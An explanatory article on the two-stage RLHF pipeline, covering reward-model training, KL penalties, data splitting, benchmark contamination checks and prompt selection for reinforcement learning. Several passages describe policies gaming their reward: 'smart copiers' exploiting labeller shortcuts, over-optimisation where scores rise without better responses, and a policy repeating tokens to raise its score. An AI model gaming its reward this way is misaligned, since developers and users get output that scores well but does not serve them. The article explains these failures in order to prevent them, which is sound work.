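# Training a reward model and fine-tuning a language model against it: data splits, reward training, reinforcement learning and evaluation

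## What the pipeline is and why it has two stages

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a two-stage method for changing how a language model responds. In the first stage, developers train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses to prompts. In the second, they fine-tune the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The method became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT this way, and Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have all used versions of it. Despite the name, the judgements used to train a reward model can now come from another AI model as well as from people.

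### Terms

A language model fresh from pretraining only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), so it continues a prompt instead of answering it. Nathan Lambert writes in the RLHF Book (2026) that a pretrained model may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", extending the pattern of questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model to imitate good responses to prompts.

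In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response, so the policy is the language model being trained. A response sampled from the policy during training is called a rollout.

Reward models usually learn from preference pairs, each of which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model and replace its final layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a single number. Training then pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means that a judge should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap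 of 2 means about 88%.

Before reinforcement learning starts, developers freeze a copy of the policy. This reference model never changes, and it lets them measure how far the policy has moved. The measure is the KL divergence (for Kullback–Leibler). For a prompt x it is the average, over responses y sampled from the policy, of

log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response and π_ref(y|x) the probability under the reference model. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to produce some response, the logarithm for that response is 0.69. Two identical models have a divergence of zero.

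The divergence also enters the training itself, as a penalty. The policy's reward for a response is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where r is the reward model's score and β is a strength that the developers set. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the rollouts similar to the text on which the reward model learned to judge.

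### The workflow from start to finish

1. Developers divide their prompts into sets for the different kinds of training and hold some back for testing. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 training prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Their model was InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT.
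2. SFT turns the pretrained model into one that answers. Later steps use this model several times over: it writes the responses that people compare, it is the policy's starting point, and a frozen copy of it is the reference model. Often the reward model starts from it too.
3. The SFT model writes two or more responses to each prompt in the reward-model set, and labellers mark the better ones. This step passes on a collection of preference pairs.
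4. Developers train the reward model on most of the pairs and test it on the rest. What they carry forward is a scorer, which in the simplest version of the pipeline stays fixed from here on.
5. Reinforcement learning needs only prompts, with no labels and no model answers. The policy writes rollouts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO updates the policy. PPO judges each rollout against a baseline that it learns as it goes, while GRPO compares rollouts from the same prompt with each other. The step yields a series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the policy.
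6. Developers compare the checkpoints with the starting model, both on the target task and on general tasks that the training should have left alone. They then choose a checkpoint, or gather fresh comparisons on the new policy's responses and return to step 3.

### Why train a scorer at all

SFT alone could in principle be sufficient if developers had enough excellent responses for the model to imitate, but such responses are expensive. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that qualities such as tone, politeness and creativity have no single correct response to write down, and that people find it much easier to compare two candidates than to compose an ideal one. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the training objective for imitation does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. Comparisons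 also provide information about what to avoid, which demonstrations do not.

Labellers could give marks out of ten instead of comparing outputs. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked for absolute scores early on and found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

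The pipeline needs a reward model because the policy produces too many rollouts during training for people to judge directly. Ziegler and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for 2 million rollouts, and for their summarisation tasks they had 60,000 human labels, or one for every 33 rollouts. Current runs also need many rollouts. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) sampled 4,096 responses for a single update of the policy in its main reinforcement learning stage. A reward model trained on a limited number of human labels can score any number of new responses, including responses to prompts that nobody has labelled.

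The other way to avoid human scoring is to write the reward by hand, which works poorly for many tasks. OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* describes researchers spending two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated robot do a backflip. The robot did one, but less elegantly than a robot trained on human comparisons. The same problem arises with text. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure for summaries, counts overlapping words, and Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries optimised for the learned reward to those optimised for ROUGE.

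### What the second stage inherits

The drawback of this arrangement is that the policy learns from a model of the human judges instead of from the judges directly, so the model's errors become part of the policy's training objective.

Ziegler and colleagues had this problem with their summaries. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, and some labellers seem to have checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. The trained policies became what the researchers call "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped the irrelevant opening. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset, but not to a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article.

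The fault there lay in the labels, and the second stage, reinforcement learning, worked correctly but reproduced it. Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier project, changed the labelling in response. They trained labellers at length, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked agreement throughout. The labellers ended up agreeing with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

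Even with careful labelling, the reward model can wrongly score responses unlike those it was trained on. Reinforcement learning can make even a few such errors matter, because it trains the policy to produce whatever responses score highly, including bad ones. This creates a risk of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the responses have stopped improving. The KL penalty is used to limit that risk.

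### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

The method began with Atari games and simulated robots rather than language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and a non-human body. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. The system needed judgements on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to train new behaviours such as a backflip. The policy and the reward model learned simultaneously rather than in two separate stages, with new comparisons arriving throughout training.

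Ziegler and colleagues moved the idea to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and penalised its KL divergence from the starting model. When they fine-tuned it for style using 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. They tried the interleaved arrangement and a second one that collects all the labels, on the original model's responses, before reinforcement learning begins. The second did as well on style and worse on summarisation, but it made training much simpler.

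Stiennon and colleagues then replaced continuous collection of comparisons with large batches, started from an SFT model, and trained on summaries of Reddit posts. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model beat the human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons, against 43% for an SFT-only model ten times its size. Part of the advantage of such models came from their longer summaries. Ouyang and colleagues extended the training from one task to instructions of every kind. Labellers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no such training.

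Writers count the stages differently. Ouyang and colleagues list three steps because they include SFT. Stiennon and colleagues also list three, but they treat SFT as the starting point and count collecting comparisons as a separate step. Liu and colleagues describe a three-stage pipeline for the model as a whole and use "two-stage" for reward-model training and reinforcement learning, which is the sense used here.

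One-stage methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They target the same KL-penalised objective with fewer components. In their standard form, the model trains on a fixed set of responses instead of its own rollouts.

### Where the pipeline stands in 2026

In 2022 this pipeline was nearly all of post-training, the work that turns a pretrained model into a product. It now shares that work with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, explains that in this newer method a program does the checking, rather than a person or a learned judge. The program might check whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the correct one, or whether code passes its tests. Where such a check exists, a learned reward adds little.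 *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning without a reward model. Every training prompt had an unambiguous automatic check, and the developers saw no reason to add a scorer whose noise could swamp the training signal.

Most requests to a chatbot have no such check. For these, developers still learn the reward, though increasingly with a generative reward model, which writes out a judgement before it gives a score or verdict. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses one to compare each rollout with a fixed reference response. *GLM-5* (2026) mixes three kinds of reward in its general training stage because each has different strengths and weaknesses. Fixed rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Reward models that output only a score are efficient and steady but easier for the policy to exploit. Generative reward models are harder to exploit,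 but their scores vary more.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and drops the separate scorer. It keeps rule-based checks for tasks that are easy to verify, and for the rest it has the policy itself grade responses against written criteria. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to grade responses as well as write them. DeepSeek reports that this requires only a small set of human annotations. Because the scorer changes along with the policy, training no longer divides cleanly into two stages.

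Developers disagree about where a learned reward belongs in the sequence. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used SFT, then reinforcement learning in many task environments, then RLHF. For Nemotron 3 Super, the company used its generative reward model throughout the main reinforcement learning stage and again in a final RLHF-only stage. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it rebuilt the process around distillation, in which one model learns to match the outputs of several specialised teachers. DeepSeek-V4 also merges its specialists this way, so a model trained with reinforcement learning may serve only as a teacher and not be released to users.

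Amazon's Rufus-Air is the recent recipe closest to the classic second stage. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put RLHF last of eight stages, after reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use. They reason that a policy should be optimised as briefly as possible against a reward it can game, though they say that some of their conclusions rest on training experience rather than full controlled comparisons. They used an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, instead of training their own, and ran the policy on 75,815 prompts from a public preference dataset, ignoring its human labels.

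The final stage raised Rufus-Air's win rate on the creative-writing half of Arena-Hard v2, a set of open-ended prompts for which an LLM judge grades the responses, from 38.6% to 53.0%. On the hard-prompt half, it rose from 83.1% to 89.1%. Rufus-Air still trails GLM-4.5-Air, another developer's post-trained version of the same base model, which scores 60.3% on the creative-writing half.

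## Splitting the data

A reward model can perform well on the pairs it trained on but badly on new ones, and a policy can have the same problem with prompts. Developers therefore split their data before they train anything. A full pipeline needs seven sets to cover each kind of training and each decision developers make.

| Set | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| SFT data | Prompts with example responses | Training the starting policy |
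| Reward-model training pairs | Preference pairs | Training the reward model |
| Reward-model validation pairs | Preference pairs | Choosing settings and deciding when to stop training |
| Reward-model test pairs | Preference pairs | Deciding whether the reward model is good enough to use |
| Reinforcement learning prompts | Prompts only | Producing rollouts |
| Checkpoint-selection prompts | Prompts only | Choosing among saved versions of the policy |
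| Final test prompts | Prompts, sometimes with reference answers | Measuring how much the chosen policy has improved |

The last two sets both test the policy, but they need to be separate because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours checkpoints that got lucky. Suppose that 20 checkpoints are all exactly as good as the starting model, and that a developer compares each of them with it on 500 prompts. Every true win rate is 50%, but if the measurement errors are independent, the highest score will be about 54% on average. The developer would need fresh prompts to find out that the top-scoring checkpoint is no better than the starting model. The reward model needs separate validation and test pairs for the same reason.

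*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) measures how much different data sources contribute to preference training. It uses 75% of each source's training pool for training and the other 25% for choosing checkpoints. The final evaluation tests every model on the same 512 pairs, drawn from a separate 10% of the data.

### The unit of splitting

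Preference data are nested. One user sends several prompts, each prompt gets several responses, and labellers compare the responses in pairs. Before splitting the data at random, a developer has to decide which of these units must be kept within a single split.

Splitting by pair is the obvious choice and a bad one. Suppose that labellers rank four responses to each prompt, which makes six pairs. The developer shuffles all the pairs in the dataset and holds out 10% of them. For any held-out pair, each of the other five pairs from its prompt has a 10% chance of landing in the test set too. The probability that at least one of them is in the training set is

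1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999

So almost every test prompt is also a training prompt, and the test measures little about how the reward model handles new prompts. Each response also appears in three pairs, and for about 98% of held-out pairs the reward model has trained on both responses. In this example, about 43% of the held-out labels follow logically from training labels, because if A beat B and B beat C, then A beats C. A reward model that had only memorised its training rankings could reach a respectable-looking score of about 72% by getting all of those pairs right and guessing on the rest.

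To fix this, the developer randomly assigns prompts rather than pairs, so that all six pairs for a prompt end up in the same set. With 1,000 prompts, the developer holds out 100 prompts and their 600 pairs for testing. *EvoFlux* (2026), which trains small models to plan sequences of tool calls, splits its preference pairs this way so that pairs for the same task don't appear in both training and validation. The 600 test pairs provide less information than 600 pairs from different prompts would, because a reward model that misinterprets a prompt is likely to get several of that prompt's pairs wrong.

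Splitting by prompt can still leak data between splits if users send near-copies. One example prompt in Ouyang et al. begins "Summarize this for a second-grade student", followed by a text. A customer might send that instruction with hundreds of different texts, and each would count as a new prompt. Splitting by user puts them all in the same split.

Splitting the data by annotator tests whether a reward model has learned preferences that other people share. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those in the group left out. The drop is small, but all the labellers had passed the same screening test, so the result applies only to new labellers similar to them.

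Splitting by source, so that the test data come from a collection not used in training, is a harder test. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model only on a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts with responses scored by GPT-4. The model reached 65.1% accuracy on WebGPT Comparisons, a set of human-labelled answers to questions that they kept out of training. When they added training data from three other collections, accuracy on those collections' test pairs rose by four to seven points, but accuracy on WebGPT rose only to 65.2%. A developer who looked only at test pairs from the training sources would have missed that the gains did not carry over to WebGPT.

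Release dates matter because the base model may have been trained on older benchmarks, and the developer may never have seen its training data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used only benchmarks released no more than a month before its base model. It singles out the Qwen2.5 models, where it says this contamination is serious enough that even spurious rewards sometimes appear to work.

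### Published splits

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers trying earlier models on OpenAI's website. They removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and kept at most 200 from any one user. They split the data by user ID, so that no user in the training set also appeared in the validation or test sets. They also filtered personal information out of the training prompts.

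The number of prompts in a set can be a poor guide to its variety. InstructGPT's validation set for reinforcement learning had 16,185 prompts, averaging 31.55 per customer, which implies only about 510 customers. The final test set had 3,196 prompts, averaging 1.81 per customer, which implies about 1,770 customers. The smaller set is probably better for judging how the model will serve a new customer.

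*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) is a cheap test bed for RLHF in which language models stand in for the labellers. It used 42,000 of its 52,000 examples and left the rest for future work. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a variant of PPO that treats short runs of tokens as single actions. It divided each of its preference datasets 20/40/40 among the three kinds of training.

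| | SFT | Reward model | Reinforcement learning | Validation | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 12,725 (17%) | 33,207 (43%) | 31,144 (40%) | 1,653, 17,887 and 16,185 for the three stages | 3,196 |
| Dubois and colleagues | 10,000 (25%) | 10,000 (25%) | 20,000 (50%) | 2,000 | 805 |
| Chai and colleagues | 20% | 40% | 40% | Varies by dataset | Drawn from the validation data |

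The percentages are shares of the training data. The reward-model figure for InstructGPT is a number of prompts. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which produced 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

The 20/40/40 split is more a convention than a finding. Chai and colleagues used DeepSpeed-Chat, a Microsoft toolkit that can blend several datasets and split the blend across the three stages. Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues (2023), in *DeepSpeed-Chat*, present it as a close replica of the InstructGPT pipeline. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) followed the same toolkit and also split its data 20/40/40 at random. Neither project reports trying other ratios, and the one they used is close to InstructGPT's 17/43/40.

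The final test sets differ more than the ratios do. Dubois and colleagues combined 805 instructions from five public test sets, not from the training data, and chose the mixture to resemble what people had typed into a public demo. Chai and colleagues computed reward-model scores on up to 2,000 validation examples, but used only 50 of them for comparisons judged by people and by GPT-4. With 50 comparisons, a measured win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

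### When data are scarce

With a small dataset, fixing the number of test pairs is better than fixing the percentage held out. If a reward model's true accuracy is 65%, a test set of 250 independent pairs estimates it to within about 6 points, 1,000 pairs to within 3, and 12,500 pairs to within 1. Holding out 10% may therefore leave too few test pairs for a useful estimate when the dataset is small, and it wastes training data when the dataset is very large.

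WebGPT Comparisons came without a validation set, so Chai and colleagues held out 5% of its 19,600 pairs, or 979. The 20/40/40 division then left roughly 7,400 pairs for the reward model, compared with about 45,000 for their largest dialogue dataset. They had difficulty training the policy on WebGPT and had to stop early when it began repeating tokens, which raised its score. They suspect that a weak reward model was the cause. They did not test whether giving the reward model a larger share of the data would have solved the problem, but a fixed ratio looks hard to justify when one stage has so few examples.

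When a dataset is small, cross-validation lets the developer use every pair for both training and testing. The developer divides the prompts into, say, five folds and trains five reward models, leaving out a different fold each time and testing the model on it. The developer can then train a final reward model on all the data and use the average of the five results as a slightly pessimistic estimate of its accuracy.

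Cross-fitting also uses the five reward models during reinforcement learning, scoring each rollout with the one model that never trained on that rollout's prompt. This would let a developer use the same prompts for reward training and reinforcement learning. However, the developer must train and run five models, and their scores may not share a zero point, because training on pairs fixes only the differences between scores. GRPO would cancel the mismatch in zero points, since it compares rollouts only with others from the same prompt.

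None of the pipelines described here uses cross-fitting to score rollouts. The five-way split by Ouyang and colleagues comes closest, but they used it only to measure accuracy. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) takes a related precaution when a weak reward model teaches a stronger one. It divides each training set in half so that the teacher labels pairs it did not train on. For Anthropic's helpfulness data, each model gets 57,698 pairs.

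### Contamination and how developers look for it

A careful split prevents overlap within a developer's own data, but public benchmarks still get into training data in several ways. The RLHF Book explains that developers scrape websites where benchmarks are posted, and that users paste benchmark questions into chatbots whose logs later become training data.

The simplest check is to look for exact copies, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. Even this can find a lot of overlap. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in the reinforcement learning data for the open model Olmo 3. Olmo's developers already had a decontamination process at the time, and have since fixed the error.

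Most teams look for shared n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. For Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues took about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each benchmark item and discarded any training example that contained at least half of the phrases from any one item. This removed 3,529 of about 9 million SFT examples, and 3,321 of the removed examples came from a single synthetic dataset of terminal commands. They ran the same process on their reinforcement learning prompts.

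*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared values of 8, 10, 13 and 20 for n, and found that anything above 8 missed examples that were raising benchmark scores. But matching on short phrases also flags harmless text. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that 42 of its roughly 10,000 prompts shared seven consecutive words with RewardBench, a public test for reward models, but that many of these matches came from a common template. Chang and colleagues found 11,874 apparent matches with one coding benchmark that turned out to be standard testing code.

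Several teams have refined the method to handle such false alarms. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives rare phrases more weight than common ones. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) removes a near match only if the two prompts also share something specific, such as a quoted title or a named person. This rule removed only 27 of 12,999 prompts.

*Tulu 3* (2024) checks only the prompts for overlap with benchmarks, because developers often replace the responses in a dataset with newly generated ones. It treats a whole training set as contaminated if the set overlaps with more than 2% of any benchmark. *SmolTulu* (2024) later checked Tulu 3's preference data. It found contamination below 1% for most benchmarks and none for the mathematics test GSM8K, but 2.72% for PopQA, a test of factual recall.

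A third kind of check compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. In principle this catches paraphrases. *Tulu 3* tried it but preferred n-grams, because it was hard to tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same topic. Chang and colleagues dealt with this by reading every close match for a few mathematics and knowledge benchmarks. A full eight-word search of those benchmarks had found 26 contaminated pairs, and the embeddings led to another 42. Reading every match seems worthwhile for the benchmarks a developer most wants to report, but it would be hard to do for everything.

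### Two overlaps in public preference data

UltraFeedback contains all the questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Cui and colleagues included them deliberately because they wanted prompts about truthfulness. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, Nathan Lambert (posting as natolambert) warned that the overlap probably gave an unrealistic boost to models trained on the data, such as Zephyr-7b-beta. Datasets derived from UltraFeedback can inherit the problem. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, a question to one model's developers, the user YodelJudo names a widely used derivative as affected and points to cleaned versions from the Allen Institute for AI and Argilla.

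The leaked prompts do not seem to explain most of the gain in truthfulness from training on UltraFeedback. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained the same SFT model on different parts of the dataset. Training on the 811 TruthfulQA prompts alone lowered the truthfulness score slightly, from 56.6 to 55.7. Training on prompts from Flan, a collection of ordinary language tasks, raised it to 62.4, and a version of the full dataset raised it to 69.3. But 811 examples make for a very short training run, and the same prompts might matter more in combination with others. A developer should still remove them, since otherwise nobody can tell how much of a TruthfulQA score comes from the leak.

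The second overlap is between a reward model's training data and the benchmark used to test it. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on about 80,000 public preference pairs, and the larger one ranked first on RewardBench. RewardBench's maintainers then told them that roughly 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. Nearly all of these came from a synthetic dataset written by Llama 3.1 405B, and the maintainers suspected that Llama had trained on RewardBench's prompts and was reproducing them. Other popular datasets also overlapped with RewardBench, including a collection of 700,000 pairs in which 15,349 prompts matched.

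Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed the contaminated pairs from the synthetic dataset and retrained, expecting lower scores if contamination had helped. Instead, the smaller model's average rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger one's from 93.8 to 94.3. They suggest that the labels on the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's criteria for a good response. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of contamination, because the retraining also used a validation set to decide when to stop, and the cleaned data still shared phrases with 460 RewardBench prompts, down from 673.

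Prompt overlap should do less harm here than in an ordinary benchmark because, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* points out, the responses in the two datasets come from different models. A reward model therefore cannot simply recall the score of a response. It can still learn what a good answer to a shared prompt looks like, so the split should keep prompts separate.

### What the checks miss

The harder problem is training data that restates a test item in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for such "semantic duplicates" of problems in two programming benchmarks, using embeddings to find candidates and a language model to judge them. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP and for about 76% of those in CodeForces. They then tested developers' published decontamination methods on these duplicates. No single method removed more than 6.5%,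 and all of them together removed 10.87% for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP.

These duplicates can raise scores on questions that have no duplicate in the training data. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Accuracy on a related benchmark did not improve, although Olmo 3 was close to guessing on it. When duplicates made up about 4 in every 10,000 training examples, the rate they estimate for real training data, accuracy on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Deleting the matched questions from a test would not remove that advantage. The experiments used SFT, so they do not show how large the effect is for reward models or reinforcement learning.

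The most reliable protection is therefore a test created after the training data were collected. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses human prompts that had not appeared before, whereas most earlier reward-model tests took theirs from language-model benchmarks. Reusing those prompts makes it harder to tell whether a reward model's test score predicts how good the resulting policy will be, because if the policy is tested on the same prompts, the two scores may agree for that reason alone. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) trained policies to check its reward-model benchmark against human preferences. It took 1,000 of its 8,000 training prompts from existing mathematics and knowledge datasets, and made sure that none of those 1,000 was in the benchmark.

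## Choosing prompts for the reinforcement learning stage

Reinforcement learning needs prompts but no labels, so developers can reuse the prompts from the reward model's preference pairs, hold back other prompts from the same source, or use a new dataset. The choice matters because the reward model has to score every rollout on those prompts, and it is much more reliable on some kinds of prompt than on others.

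Using the same prompts for reward model training and reinforcement learning is often confused with drawing prompts for both stages from the same distribution, meaning a similar mix of topics, lengths and styles. Suppose a company has logged 60,000 customer prompts. If it shuffles them and uses half for the reward model and half for reinforcement learning, no prompt appears in both stages, but the distribution is the same. If it uses all 60,000 in both stages, the prompts and the distribution both match. If it trains the reward model on customer prompts and the policy on competition mathematics, neither matches.

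### Separate prompts or familiar ones

The argument for using separate prompts is that a reward model can memorise quirks of particular prompts instead of learning general signs of quality. For example, if a hurried labeller preferred a bad answer to one travel question because it mentioned a cruise, the reward model may learn to score answers that mention cruises highly on that question. If the policy then trains on the same question, it will try many answers and drift towards those that mention cruises, which raises the training reward without helping users. On a question it had never seen, the reward model would have to rely on what it learned from the whole dataset, where one labeller's mistake has little effect.

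A developer can estimate this risk before reinforcement learning starts by comparing the reward model's accuracy on its training pairs with its accuracy on held-out pairs. A large gap means the model has memorised a lot.

A reward model is most accurate close to its training data, so reusing its training prompts for reinforcement learning gives the policy fewer errors to learn from. Held-back prompts from the same source would offer the same benefit without the risk of memorisation, though holding them back leaves fewer prompts for training the reward model. This matters for a team working from a small public dataset, but hardly at all for a company with a steady supply of user prompts.

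### What developers have done

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Nemotron-Cascade* that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made reinforcement learning unstable or caused it to collapse, because the scores were inaccurate or misleading. For NVIDIA's two reasoning models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, they therefore took the reinforcement learning prompts from the 82,000 preference pairs used to train the reward model. But they kept the SFT prompts entirely separate from the reinforcement learning prompts so that the policy could not rely on memorised answers.

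This is only one team's experience, and Wang and colleagues give no figures for the failed runs. They also don't report trying held-back prompts from the same sources, so their account supports using familiar prompts but doesn't show whether those must be the same prompts the reward model trained on. Reuse may also have been safer for them than for most teams, because they trained the reward model for only one pass over its data, which limits memorisation.

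Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR ELSE*, treat possible overlap between their reward model's training prompts and their reinforcement learning prompts as a weakness of their experiment. They tested PPO-OR, a variant of PPO that limits each update with a smoother rule. They trained the reward model on 8,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of dialogue comparisons, and took the reinforcement learning prompts from the same dataset, but did not document how many prompts the two stages shared. PPO-OR's final average score was 0.500, compared with 0.195 for ordinary PPO, but these are the reward model's scores on training rollouts. They warn that overlap may have inflated the scores, and that the inflation may not cancel out in the comparison, even though both methods used the same setup.

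The reward model's low accuracy is probably a bigger problem in that experiment than overlap. The model ranked only 60–61% of its own training pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%, so it cannot have memorised very much. A reward model this weak limits the results however carefully the prompts are split.

Rane and colleagues also describe a stricter practice of using separate prompts for each stage and for the final evaluation, much like the seven-set split described earlier. They say this is common in larger projects, though NVIDIA's reuse shows that not every large project does it. The paper recommends the separation for future work but does not measure its effect.

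Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, come closest to satisfying both arguments. Their reward model, POLAR, scores a rollout by comparing it with a reference response. They fine-tuned POLAR on 150,000 labelled examples and trained policies on 1.25 million prompts, taking both mainly from public datasets such as UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They made sure that no reinforcement learning prompt had appeared in what they call SFT. This seems to mean the fine-tuning of the reward model, since the policies in their main experiments were ready-made chat models.

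For comparison, Dou and colleagues trained a conventional 7-billion-parameter reward model on the same preference pairs, without POLAR's pretraining or reference responses. Reinforcement learning against it still raised the average score of one policy, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, from 56.49 to 59.73 across 20 benchmarks. A conventional reward model can evidently work with new prompts from familiar sources. But they did no run that used the same prompts for reward training and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether using separate prompts helped.

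| | Prompts shared with the reward model's training data | Same distribution | Evidence about the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Unfamiliar prompts often caused instability, but no figures |
| Rane and colleagues | Not documented | Yes | None, though they name overlap as a possible bias |
| Dou and colleagues | No | Largely | Successful training, but no run with shared prompts |

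None of these projects compared the options directly. A clean test would train three copies of a policy against the same reward model: one on the reward model's own prompts, one on held-back prompts from the same source, and one on prompts from elsewhere. An independent judge would then compare the three policies on fresh prompts. The gap between the first two policies would measure the effect of reusing prompts, and the gap between the last two would measure the effect of changing the distribution. On the distribution question, *RewardBench 2* found worse policies when the prompts in the two stages were badly matched.

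Until somebody runs that test, the best default is probably to split one pool of prompts at random between reward training and reinforcement learning, so that the two stages use different prompts from the same distribution. If the pool is too small to split, reusing the same prompts in both stages seems less risky than running reinforcement learning on prompts from a different distribution, provided that the developer evaluates the policy on prompts that neither model has trained on.

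### How Amazon chose prompts for Rufus-Air

Teams that download a reward model cannot split its training data themselves, so they have to find prompts that suit the finished model. Amazon used a downloaded reward model in the final stage of Rufus-Air in 2026, and Chang and colleagues describe what it tried.

They wanted this stage to fix two problems. Responses had grown longer during earlier training without becoming correspondingly more useful, and no earlier stage had explicitly checked the final response for harmful or incoherent content. They considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts. Before training, they removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses and used their Skywork reward model to score the rest.

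| Dataset | Examples before filtering | Examples after filtering | Average score, preferred response | Average score, rejected response | Average length in tokens, preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 84,402 | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 |
| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 |
| HH-RLHF | 112,052 | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 |

The scores have no common zero point across datasets, so HH-RLHF's negative scores do not show that it is the worst of the three. The gap between preferred and rejected responses is more informative. It is largest for HelpSteer3, at 6.65 points, which suggests that the reward model's confidence is highest on that dataset.

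HelpSteer3 turned out to be a poor choice for reinforcement learning. Its prompts cover more varied and complex tasks, and the reward model had trouble scoring the policy's rollouts on them reliably. The reward rose slowly, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and instruction following. Scoring a dataset's existing responses was therefore a poor guide to how well its prompts would work in training, where the reward model has to judge new responses from a much stronger policy.

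HH-RLHF also caused problems when Chang and colleagues trained on all of its prompts. Other abilities declined noticeably, especially coding and instruction following, so they applied the filter, which removed 36,237 examples, or about a third of the dataset. The filter is an odd choice here because it is based on the recorded responses, and reinforcement learning uses only the prompts. Perhaps prompts with empty or garbled replies are often defective themselves.

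They also found that prompts for agentic tasks and for instruction following worked badly here, since the reward model was unreliable at judging whether a response satisfied a complicated set of constraints. In the end they used the filtered HH-RLHF prompts. They describe these findings as the results of training ablations, but they publish no scores for the rejected options and don't explain why they did not use Arena Human Preference.

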